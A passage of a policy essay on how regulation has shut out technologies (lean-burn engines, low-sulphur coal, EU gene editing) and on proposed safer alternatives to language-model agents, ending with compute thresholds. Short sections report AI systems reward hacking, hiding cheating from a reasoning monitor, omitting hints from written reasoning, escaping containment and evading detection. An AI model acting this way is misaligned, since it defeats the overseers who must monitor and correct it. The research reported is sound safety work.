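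The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested three cars with Honda's CVCC engine in December 1972. According to Honda's company history *The CVCC Engine*, one of them had already completed 50,000 miles of endurance testing, and the engine became the first to meet the emissions limits planned for 1975. It met them without a catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine. Toyota bought a licence that month, and Ford, Chrysler and Isuzu followed.

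Engineers in Detroit objected that the engine lacked power, used too much fuel and would not suit large V-8s. Abernathy and Ronan report that tests by the EPA, Honda and others disproved this. From 1974 to 1977, cars with the engine had the best mileage ratings of the 300 that the EPA tested. Up to this point, the law had allowed an unconventional design to compete.

Nitrogen oxides were the problem for lean engines such as Honda's CVCC. The Act set a 1976 deadline for them, later than for other pollutants, which Congress and the EPA then postponed, and a looser limit of 1 gram per mile applied from 1981. Most carmakers met it with the three-way catalyst, which uses the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust to remove the oxygen from nitrogen oxides. The catalyst does this well only when the engine burns air and fuel at a ratio of almost exactly 14.7 to 1. A lean engine produces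 less nitrogen oxide, but its exhaust contains spare oxygen, which reacts with the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons first and leaves most of the nitrogen oxides untouched. This mattered more at lower limits, and Honda dropped the CVCC during the 1980s.

Honda returned to lean burn in 1992 with the Civic VX, a very fuel-efficient small car. California had a tighter nitrogen-oxide limit, so buyers there got a version that did not run lean and used somewhat more fuel. This is unusually direct evidence that the limit, rather than a lack of demand or skill, kept lean burn out of the state.

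The lean engine used less fuel but emitted more nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Congress set a separate limit for each pollutant and gave no credit for saving fuel, so the engine's fuel economy could not offset its nitrogen oxides. The result was hardly an accident, though one can disagree with the priorities behind it. The loss was also reversible, since Honda could sell the design again wherever the limits allowed it.

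### A scrubber on every new coal plant

Sulphur dioxide from coal plants causes acid rain. A plant can reduce its emissions by burning low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, which washes the gas out of the smoke. US federal rules from 1971 limited emissions from new plants to 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat, and a plant burning low-sulphur coal could often meet that limit without a scrubber.

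Congress changed this in 1977 (Popp, 2001, *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*; journal version 2003). A new plant now had to stay under 1.2 pounds and also remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide its coal would otherwise release, or 70% if it emitted less than 0.6 pounds. The change was meant to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal by making it less attractive to switch fuels.

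Under the rule, a new plant complied if it burned dirty coal and used a scrubber to remove 90% of the pollution, cutting emissions from 8 pounds per million BTU to 0.8. A new plant that emitted the same 0.8 pounds by burning clean western coal without a scrubber did not comply. The rule looked like a performance standard because it contained a number, but that number measured the percentage of pollution the equipment removed, not the amount the plant emitted.

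In 1990 Congress repealed the percentage requirement and created a market in emission permits. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest generating units needed a permit for every ton they released, and a plant that cut more than it had to could sell its spare permits. In that first year, by an estimate that Popp cites, 45% of the reduction came from scrubbing and 55% from switching to other fuels, mostly low-sulphur coal. A major reason for the switching was that railway deregulation had made coal from the western states cheaper to transport. The trading system let plants cut emissions by using this coal, while the 1977 rule would have stopped new plants from doing so.

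Economists expected trading to produce more invention as well. Popp found that patents on sulphur-dioxide control had in fact peaked before trading began. To see whether the type of invention had changed, he built a measure of the knowledge available in each year t:

K(t) = Σₛ e^(−β₁s) (1 − e^(−β₂(s+1))) PAT(t−s)

PAT(t−s) is the number of patents granted s years earlier, β₁ sets how quickly a patent becomes obsolete, and β₂ sets how quickly its contents spread. With Popp's preferred values, β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.25, a patent has its greatest effect after four years. He then related this measure to the removal efficiency of 180 scrubbers, controlling for coal prices and the rules each plant faced.

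Patents from before 1990 reduced the cost of running scrubbers but had almost no effect on how much sulphur dioxide they removed. Four years after it was granted, one such patent raised removal efficiency by 0.0003%, compared with 0.024% for a patent from the 1990s. Under the 1977 rule, 44% of new scrubbers removed exactly 90% of the sulphur dioxide, and only 17% removed more. Of the scrubbers that Popp assigns to the period of the 1990 Act, 73% removed at least 95%, letting through at most half as much as a scrubber that removes 90%.

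Good inventions from the 1970s may have gone unused until there was demand for them. Popp tested this possibility by assuming that patents took 17 years to have their full effect, and the older ones still made almost no difference. The comparison has other weaknesses. It is a before-and-after study of one country, patents vary greatly in value, and the 1990 Act also gave extra permits to plants with scrubbers that removed at least 90%, so trading was not the only incentive.

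The 1977 rule foreclosed low-sulphur coal only temporarily. Mines already produced it and older plants already burned it, so utilities could expand its use soon after the rule changed. The rule probably did more lasting harm to scrubbers, the technology it favoured, because for more than a decade engineers had little reason to make them remove more pollution.

### Gene editing under a law from 2001

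Plant breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the few plants with useful ones. This is a form of mutagenesis, which alters a plant's DNA without inserting any from another species. Transgenesis, which inserts a foreign gene, was what most worried the European legislators who adopted the directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in 2001. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which came into use from 2012, can make a specific mutation at a chosen place in the DNA.

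The directive covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally, so whether it covers a plant depends on how the breeder made it. It exempts mutagenesis techniques with a long record of safe use. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this exemption did not extend to techniques that had emerged since the directive was adopted (*Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). The judges reasoned that these newer techniques could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and could produce new varieties at a rate "out of all proportion" to the older methods. A wheat plant with many random mutations from radiation was therefore exempt, while one with a single edited mutation needed a full risk assessment, authorisation, labelling and monitoring.

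The Court was applying a precautionary law, and its worry about speed was reasonable. But a new technique cannot build the long safety record needed for an exemption if the law keeps crops made with it out of the fields.

The approval procedure was also a serious obstacle. According to *The Economics of Regulating New Plant Breeding Technologies*, EU farmers grew only one GMO crop in 2017, an insect-resistant maize, on 131,535 hectares. *Regulatory Barriers to Innovative Plant Breeding in Canada* cites an estimate that developing and approving a gene-edited crop takes 5 years and $10.5 million if regulators treat it as conventional, but 14 years and $24.5 million if they treat it as a GMO.

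The best evidence of how breeders responded to the ruling comes from an interested party, the seed industry association Euroseeds. *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques* (Jorasch, 2020), written by a Euroseeds employee, reports the association's survey of 62 companies. About 40% of small and medium-sized companies and 33% of large ones (two of about six) said they had stopped or reduced gene-editing research after the ruling. Companies had a reason to emphasise the harm, because Euroseeds ran the survey to give the European Commission evidence for a possible change in the law. However, over 90% of Euroseeds' direct members in plant breeding replied, and around half of the smaller companies said that at least some of their projects had continued at the same level.

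Patents are weaker evidence of the ruling's effect. *The evolving landscape around genome editing in agriculture* reports that Europe holds 8% of agricultural CRISPR patents, compared with 60% for China and 26% for the United States. Without the shares from before 2018, it is hard to tell how much the ruling contributed to this gap, and Europe was a hostile market for genetically modified crops long before then.

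On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted a regulation titled *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*. It divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have only changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, within limits on their size and number. Once an authority confirms that a plant meets these criteria, the law will treat it as conventional. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GMO rules, as do plants with genes from species they could not breed with. One argument for the reform was that laboratories often cannot tell an edited mutation from a natural one.

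The new law still regulates some organisms by the method used to make them. It excludes edited plants that tolerate herbicides from category 1, although its preamble says that such plants can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". Edited animals and microorganisms also remain under the old rules, because less is known about their safety.

The European Commission gives 17 July 2028 as the date from which the regulation applies, ten years after the ruling. *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, in the Europe Sun, lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the edited products already on sale or in advanced development outside the EU. Clearly, the technique was viable and the EU's rules put it at a disadvantage. But the loss may not be permanent. In Jorasch's survey, all the large companies, 86% of the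 medium-sized ones and nearly 70% of the small ones said they would invest if the law treated edited plants as conventional. Europe can also buy much of what it missed from abroad, though it may have fewer breeding companies of its own.

### Unleaded petrol and the catalytic converter

Rules can also create room for a technology. Lead in petrol coats the metals in a catalytic converter and stops them working, so carmakers couldn't rely on converters while most filling stations sold only leaded fuel. Oil companies had little reason to supply unleaded fuel until there were cars that needed it. The EPA broke this deadlock by requiring larger stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974, just before converters arrived on the 1975 models. Leaded petrol then declined as drivers scrapped their older cars. By making converters practical, the same rules later helped push out lean-burn engines.

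Nitrogen oxide controls for power plants followed a similar pattern. The historian David Hounshell and his co-authors studied patents from Japan, Germany and the United States and found that innovations in control technology appeared only after each government had imposed strict limits. Newer generations of the equipment then cost less. Without regulation, nobody had a reason to invent it, because plant owners earn nothing from the public benefit of cleaner air.

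### What the closures had in common

| Case | What the rule specified | What lost ground | Was it better? | What reversal took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Safety criteria suited to light-water fuel and cooling | Gas-cooled and molten-salt designs in the US | Unclear | A new licensing route, 70 years after the first rules |
| US cars | Grams of each pollutant per mile | Lean-burn engines | Yes on fuel, no on nitrogen oxides | Lean burn returned where limits allowed |
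| Coal plants | Share of sulphur dioxide to remove | Low-sulphur coal without a scrubber | Cheaper for many plants | Repeal after 13 years, then a fairly quick switch |
| Gene editing in the EU | Method of production | Gene-edited crops | Probably, for some crops | Ten years from the ruling to new rules |
| Unleaded petrol | Sale of lead-free fuel | Leaded petrol | No | – |

The reactor, coal and gene-editing rules all depended on the means rather than the result. They treated equally clean power plants, or crops with the same mutation, differently depending on the method used. The car rule shows that specifying a result does not guarantee neutrality. Congress left the technology open, but the limits still favoured engines that could use one particular catalyst.

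Established technology also tended to face lighter requirements. Congress spared existing coal plants the scrubber requirement because refitting them would have been expensive. The EU exempted older forms of mutagenesis, and a light-water developer could use criteria that already fitted its design. There were sensible reasons for each, but together they meant that new technology usually had to pay for extra proof or equipment when it had the least revenue.

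Technologies seem to have recovered more easily when people had kept using them elsewhere. Low-sulphur coal never left the market, and plant breeders in China and the United States kept editing crops. Gas-cooled reactors stayed in use in fewer places, and each new attempt had to rebuild much of the necessary experience. Cimoli and Dosi's account would predict this loss of tacit knowledge, although the reactors' technical problems would have slowed their return anyway.

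These cases cannot show how often regulation forecloses a technology. They are well known because somebody complained about the rule, and a fair estimate would also have to count the many rules that had no such effect. deLeon warned against drawing too much from six countries' experience with one technology, and comparing reactors with crops is riskier still. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a design that disappears before anyone builds a prototype leaves historians little to study.

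AI products change faster than the technologies in these earlier cases. A reactor or a coal plant runs for decades, while AI developers replace their leading models within about a year, so a bad rule should leave less obsolete equipment behind. The greater risk is that research teams disperse, and a delay as long as the ten years for Europe's edited crops would give them plenty of time to do so.

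## Which alternatives might be safer, and how strong is the case for them?

Foreclosing an approach to AI does little harm if the approach had nothing to offer. Several groups of researchers think their designs are safer than large language models acting as agents. These designs include predictors with no goals of their own, systems that come with mathematical proofs, collections of narrow tools, machines that plan with a learned model of the physical world, and models simple enough for people to read. Most are not developed enough for anyone to have tested whether they are safer, and some rivals to language models could be more dangerous.

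### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and his co-authors proposed "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. He and his co-authors worry that current training creates goals nobody intended. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who want things such as their own survival, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for the effects of its answers.

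The replacement is a Predictor, a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Two features of the Predictor's training should keep it free of goals.

The first is how developers prepare the data. If an article claims that a drug works, the training set records only that the author wrote this, with the date and source. Whether the drug works is treated as a hidden variable. The Predictor estimates the probability that it does, because the answer helps explain why people wrote what they did. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven mathematics enter as facts. The Predictor therefore learns to explain human text instead of continuing it, so it treats a plea not to be switched off as evidence about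 whoever wrote it.

The second is that nothing in training may depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. A forecaster who earns rewards for being right can gain by making the forecast come true, like a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil. Training on a fixed dataset removes this incentive. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and a separate piece of code, the Guardrail, uses those forecasts to compare two probabilities of a specified harm H:

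Δ = logit P(H if the answer goes out) − logit P(H if it does not), where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p))

If Δ reaches a set threshold, the user gets no answer. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and the Guardrail estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. They sort all possible Predictors into groups with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. At every step of training,

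P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because the difficult claims are in the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 10,000 separate replies for serious harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

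Errors in neural networks are often far from independent, though, since one false belief can affect thousands of answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not assume independence and that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too high by finding dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is low. The theorem also defines danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data do not reveal.

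Scientist AI is still mostly theory. The 2026 paper lists requirements for preparing the data but gives no complete algorithm, and it leaves the main empirical tests to future work. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training core components at scale, and in September it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring magazine article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

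The design gives up training on results, which is how today's agents learn to finish long tasks. Surrounding code would have to supply any agency, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says its safety argument does not cover larger agents built from the model and such code, deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. LawZero first plans to use Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents and block risky actions, which would make it an addition to the dominant approach. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats it as one component, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

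### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers calculate the load a bridge can bear instead of loading it until it falls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David "davidad" Dalrymple, Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes a similar approach for AI, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

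The proof often takes the form of a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. One kind gives every state of the system a score V that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected score never rises from one step to the next, then

P(ever reaching an unsafe state) ≤ V(starting state)

Suppose a controller is draining a tank 20 cm deep that starts half full. At each step the level falls by 1 cm with probability 2/3 or rises by 1 cm with probability 1/3, and the process stops when the tank is empty. Let V = 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance to the brim in centimetres. A rise doubles V and a fall halves it, so its expected value after each step is V(2 × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3) = V. Since V starts at 2⁻¹⁰ and equals 1 at the brim, the chance of an overflow is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

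Anyone can check that calculation without trusting whoever found V, so even an unreliable AI could safely search for it. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a faulty pump makes the level equally likely to rise or fall, the real chance of an overflow is 50%, even though the proof contains no mistake. A tank is easy to model, but nobody has a comparable model of how a chatbot's advice affects a million people, or a precise definition of the harms to rule out.

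The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run valuable systems, such as an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

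The programme is now much narrower. ARIA cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he thought general models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for that work went to software tools instead. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical equipment. Ammann, the programme's new director, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that by May 2026 agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and the goal had changed to society's resilience to AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The programme ends in 2027.

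This retreat happened because the dominant approach improved so quickly, not because of regulation. A government agency stopped funding a specialised rival and began building tools for language models to use.

The best results for formal proof come from an earlier American military programme, HACMS. Its verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Ammann concedes that proofs have become disproportionately harder to write as systems grow, and is betting that AI agents will change this. The bet is reasonable, given how good AI has become at machine-checked mathematics. If it succeeds, society would gain valuable, safer software written by AI, but no guarantee of how the AI that wrote it would behave.

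### Narrow tools and bundles of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI needs to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. One service might propose designs for an aircraft part, another might criticise them, and a third might run the simulations. He argued that together such services could match a superintelligent agent at any task, including developing new services, without any of them pursuing a long-term goal.

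Individual services of this kind already work very well. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It can't send an email or run a program, so it could hardly resist being shut down. But people can misuse a narrow tool. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed their drug-discovery software to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

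The main objection to Drexler's plan is economic. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outcompete tools because they can decide for themselves what to look up, compute or try next. His prediction has mostly held in the market, where general models now do much of the translation, summarising and coding that used to need separate systems. Companies also run teams of agents with separate roles, which resembles Drexler's idea, but these agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions. Only their permissions limit them to narrow tasks, and a flaw in the model may affect the agent doing the work and the agent checking it in the same way.

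### World models and energy-based systems

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion.

LeCun's main design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an observation, such as a few frames of video, into a list of numbers s that summarises it. Another network predicts the summary of what comes next, given an action a. The "energy" measures how badly a possible future fits the prediction:

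E = ‖s(next) − Predict(s(now), a)‖

A low energy means the future is plausible. Predicting summaries lets the system ignore details it cannot foresee, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The main technical danger is that the encoder gives every scene the same summary. The predictions would then always be correct but useless, so the training objective needs extra terms to prevent this.

To act, the system searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted result has the lowest cost. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed that designers make some of these costs permanent, and he has since argued that such guardrails would make the system controllable. A planner with a fixed cost for hurting people would reject any plan predicted to hurt someone, whereas training a language model to be harmless makes bad outputs less likely.

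Like a formal guarantee, that protection depends on an accurate world model and a complete list of harms. A planner also searches hard for plans that score well, so it tends to find the cases where the scoring leaves something out or the model is wrong. It plans in lists of numbers, so a supervisor has no written reasoning to read.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while LeCun was still there, is the best public evidence that the method works. After learning from more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings, it reportedly succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up and moving unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. Newer papers from LeCun's circle show that current models are still brittle, according to Tech Times, and none of this work tests the guardrails.

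LeCun's case is mostly about capability. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. That claim now looks weak for mathematics and software but may still hold for robots. He also has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He and Bengio both want to replace the dominant approach, but LeCun wants to build goals into AI systems, while Bengio wants to remove them.

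### Models that people can read

Some models are transparent by design. A generalised additive model, for example, adds up a separate effect for each input:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

A doctor can view each f as a curve. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how this helped them with a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma at lower risk than others because the hospitals in the data had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent asthma patients home. The researchers could see the mistake and remove the term, whereas the same pattern could easily have gone unnoticed in an ordinary neural network.

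The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones for high-stakes decisions based on data in which each variable has a useful meaning. Text and images are harder, because a single pixel or letter has no useful meaning by itself.

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and a program of geometric rules works out what follows. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Anyone can check the proof, but the reason for each suggestion is hidden in the network. The method also needs a subject with exact rules, which medicine and politics lack.

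Developers may be able to make language models themselves easier to interpret. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models, small enough for researchers to trace by hand. But the method needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same ability, which no commercial developer would accept.

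The value of such designs depends on how opaque ordinary networks are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the standard view that each neuron mixes many unrelated concepts and so reveals little on its own. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

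These results weaken the argument that only a new architecture can make AI understandable, but they do not make a frontier model readable in the way that Caruana's was. Even if an auditor looking for a hidden goal knew what each neuron responds to, they would still need to follow how millions of neurons work together.

### The safety advantages of language models

Before language models, researchers worried most about how to tell a machine what people want. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly even as its boat caught fire, and never finished the race. Language models learn from a great deal of text about what people value and how they expect others to behave. Developers can describe the behaviour they want in ordinary English, and the model will usually understand what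 they mean, though it may not act accordingly.

Bengio and LawZero think human text is also the source of the danger, because it teaches drives such as self-preservation along with values. Not all of their collaborators see imitation as the main problem. Michael Cohen, a co-author of the 2026 safety paper, wrote *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* (2025) with Marcus Hutter. If they are right, the risk comes largely from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, and more of that training increases the risk.

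A second advantage is that today's models do part of their reasoning in words, which can make cheating easier to catch. In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another during programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning, however, the monitored model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

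Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Readable reasoning is therefore a real but fragile advantage, and a design that reasons entirely in lists of numbers would lack it. Whether rules should protect readable reasoning is a question for governance.

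Language models also benefit from years of safety research. Thousands of people have attacked them, studied their failures and developed ways to monitor them, and a new design would start with little of this. But language models have this advantage partly because of their early lead. A rival that had received the same attention might have an equally good safety record, so comparing current records favours whichever approach came first.

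These advantages have not made language-model agents safe. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that, in the months before September 2026, agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them, such as cyberattacks. Incidents like these justify looking for alternatives, but they provide little evidence about whether any particular alternative would be safer.

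### Some rivals could be more dangerous

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety, expects the most powerful future systems to work more like a brain than a language model. They would learn continuously from experience, build their own model of the world and choose plans according to a built-in reward. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) and later essays, he argues that these systems would be harder to make safe than language models. Language models behave decently much of the time because they imitate people, whereas a brain-like learner would get its motives from its reward function. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that reliably produces kindness or honesty. Humans have innate social drives, but neuroscientists don't understand them well enough for AI developers to copy them.

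Byrnes made a similar criticism of LeCun's 2022 design, whose built-in costs work much like a reward. Scientist AI avoids the problem by having no reward for outcomes, and a narrow tool limits the damage. The objection therefore applies much more to some alternatives than to others.

The evidence for Byrnes's argument is thin. No brain-like system approaches human ability, and the boat that circled the lagoon was in a simple video game. Language models are also becoming more like the systems he fears, as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of their training. But his argument shows that a rule could make people safer by keeping an alternative off the market.

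### How far each candidate has come

Each alternative should be graded on the safety feature its supporters claim, because a system can work well without being any safer. In the table, "demonstrated" means that working systems have the feature for the jobs they do. "Partly built" means that important pieces exist, but nobody has shown that the whole system delivers the promised safety. "Proposal" means that there are arguments for the approach but no working system.

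| Approach | What exists in late 2026 | What nobody has shown | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | A design and a conditional theorem | An accurate Predictor without hidden goals | Proposal |
| Formal guarantees for software | Verified components that survived attack | Affordable proofs for very large systems | Demonstrated |
| Formal guarantees for general AI | Tools for modelling and proof | A usable world model and definition of harm | Proposal |
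| Single narrow tools | AlphaFold and similar systems | Protection against misuse | Demonstrated |
| Bundles of services in place of a general agent | Teams of agents with limited roles | Limits that hold when all share one model | Partly built |
| World-model planners | Robots that handle simple objects | Guardrail costs that work in practice | Partly built |
| Readable models for data in tables | Additive models and short lists of rules | Equal accuracy on every task | Demonstrated |
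| Readable or neurosymbolic general models | Small sparse transformers, AlphaGeometry | Frontier ability at a reasonable cost | Partly built |

The demonstrated approaches all do limited jobs, and none could replace a general-purpose agent today. Foreclosing the more ambitious approaches could prevent researchers from finding out whether they work.

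## Which designs do compute thresholds and training limits favour?

Compute thresholds mostly spare alternatives to the dominant approach, because few of them need nearly as much computation as a frontier language model. The exceptions are designs that use extra computation to be safer or easier to understand. Among language models, thresholds favour techniques that improve a model without adding much to its training computation. OpenAI has proposed limits based on how well models predict text, which would largely remove that advantage but create a new problem, since some designs do not predict text.

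### Where the lines are

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one because of its abilities or number of users.

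In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission gave a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can also generate language or turn text into images or video. In the guidelines' examples, a model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather falls outside the definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP. A robot planner that outputs movements would not meet the indicator either, however much computation its training took, although the Commission could still decide that it was general-purpose.

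American rules started from 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use this threshold, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and both reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after it leaked in October 2026 and safety advocates attacked it as too weak.

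| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Indicator of a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright | In use |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety reports and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
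| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10²⁵ | Regulation as a frontier model | Proposal |

### How a sparse model stays under the line

For a transformer, the usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

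In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, divides much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts take up memory but do no arithmetic on that token, so they don't count towards N.

Suppose a developer trains one model of each kind on 15 trillion tokens:

- Dense, 300 billion parameters: 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP
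- Sparse, 50 billion active parameters: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The dense model uses well over the EU's compute threshold for training, while the sparse model uses less than half of it, even if the sparse model has more parameters in total. The sparse model's developer could double the training text and still stay below the threshold.

Two real models show how large the difference can be. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek reported that its model outperformed Llama 3.1 on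 most benchmarks. The EU's presumption applied to Llama 3.1 but not to DeepSeek-V3.

### Rivals that need little computation, and some that need a lot

Most alternatives to large language models fall far below these thresholds and limits. A generalised additive model can run on a laptop. The research group Epoch AI puts the training of AlphaFold 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 3,000 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Thresholds give such methods an advantage, because only their larger competitors have to pay for tests and reports, but it is probably too small to matter. Arthur's model implies that a minor subsidy cannot revive a technology the market has already excluded, and compliance costs are tiny next to the billions that frontier companies spend.

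An alternative design also loses the exemption if it succeeds by scaling past the compute threshold. If Bengio's Scientist AI works, for example, it could take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and face duties written with chatbots and agents in mind.

Compute thresholds are a worse problem for the readable transformers that Leo Gao and colleagues built, which needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. An ordinary model trained with 10²³ FLOP is a hundred times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but an equally capable readable one would need 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and so reach or exceed it. The threshold would burden the model that auditors could trace by hand and spare the opaque one, because it counts training compute without considering whether the extra compute made the model readable. For now, the cost of the computation is a much bigger obstacle than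 the law, and nobody has built such a model at that size.

### Distillation and computation at run time

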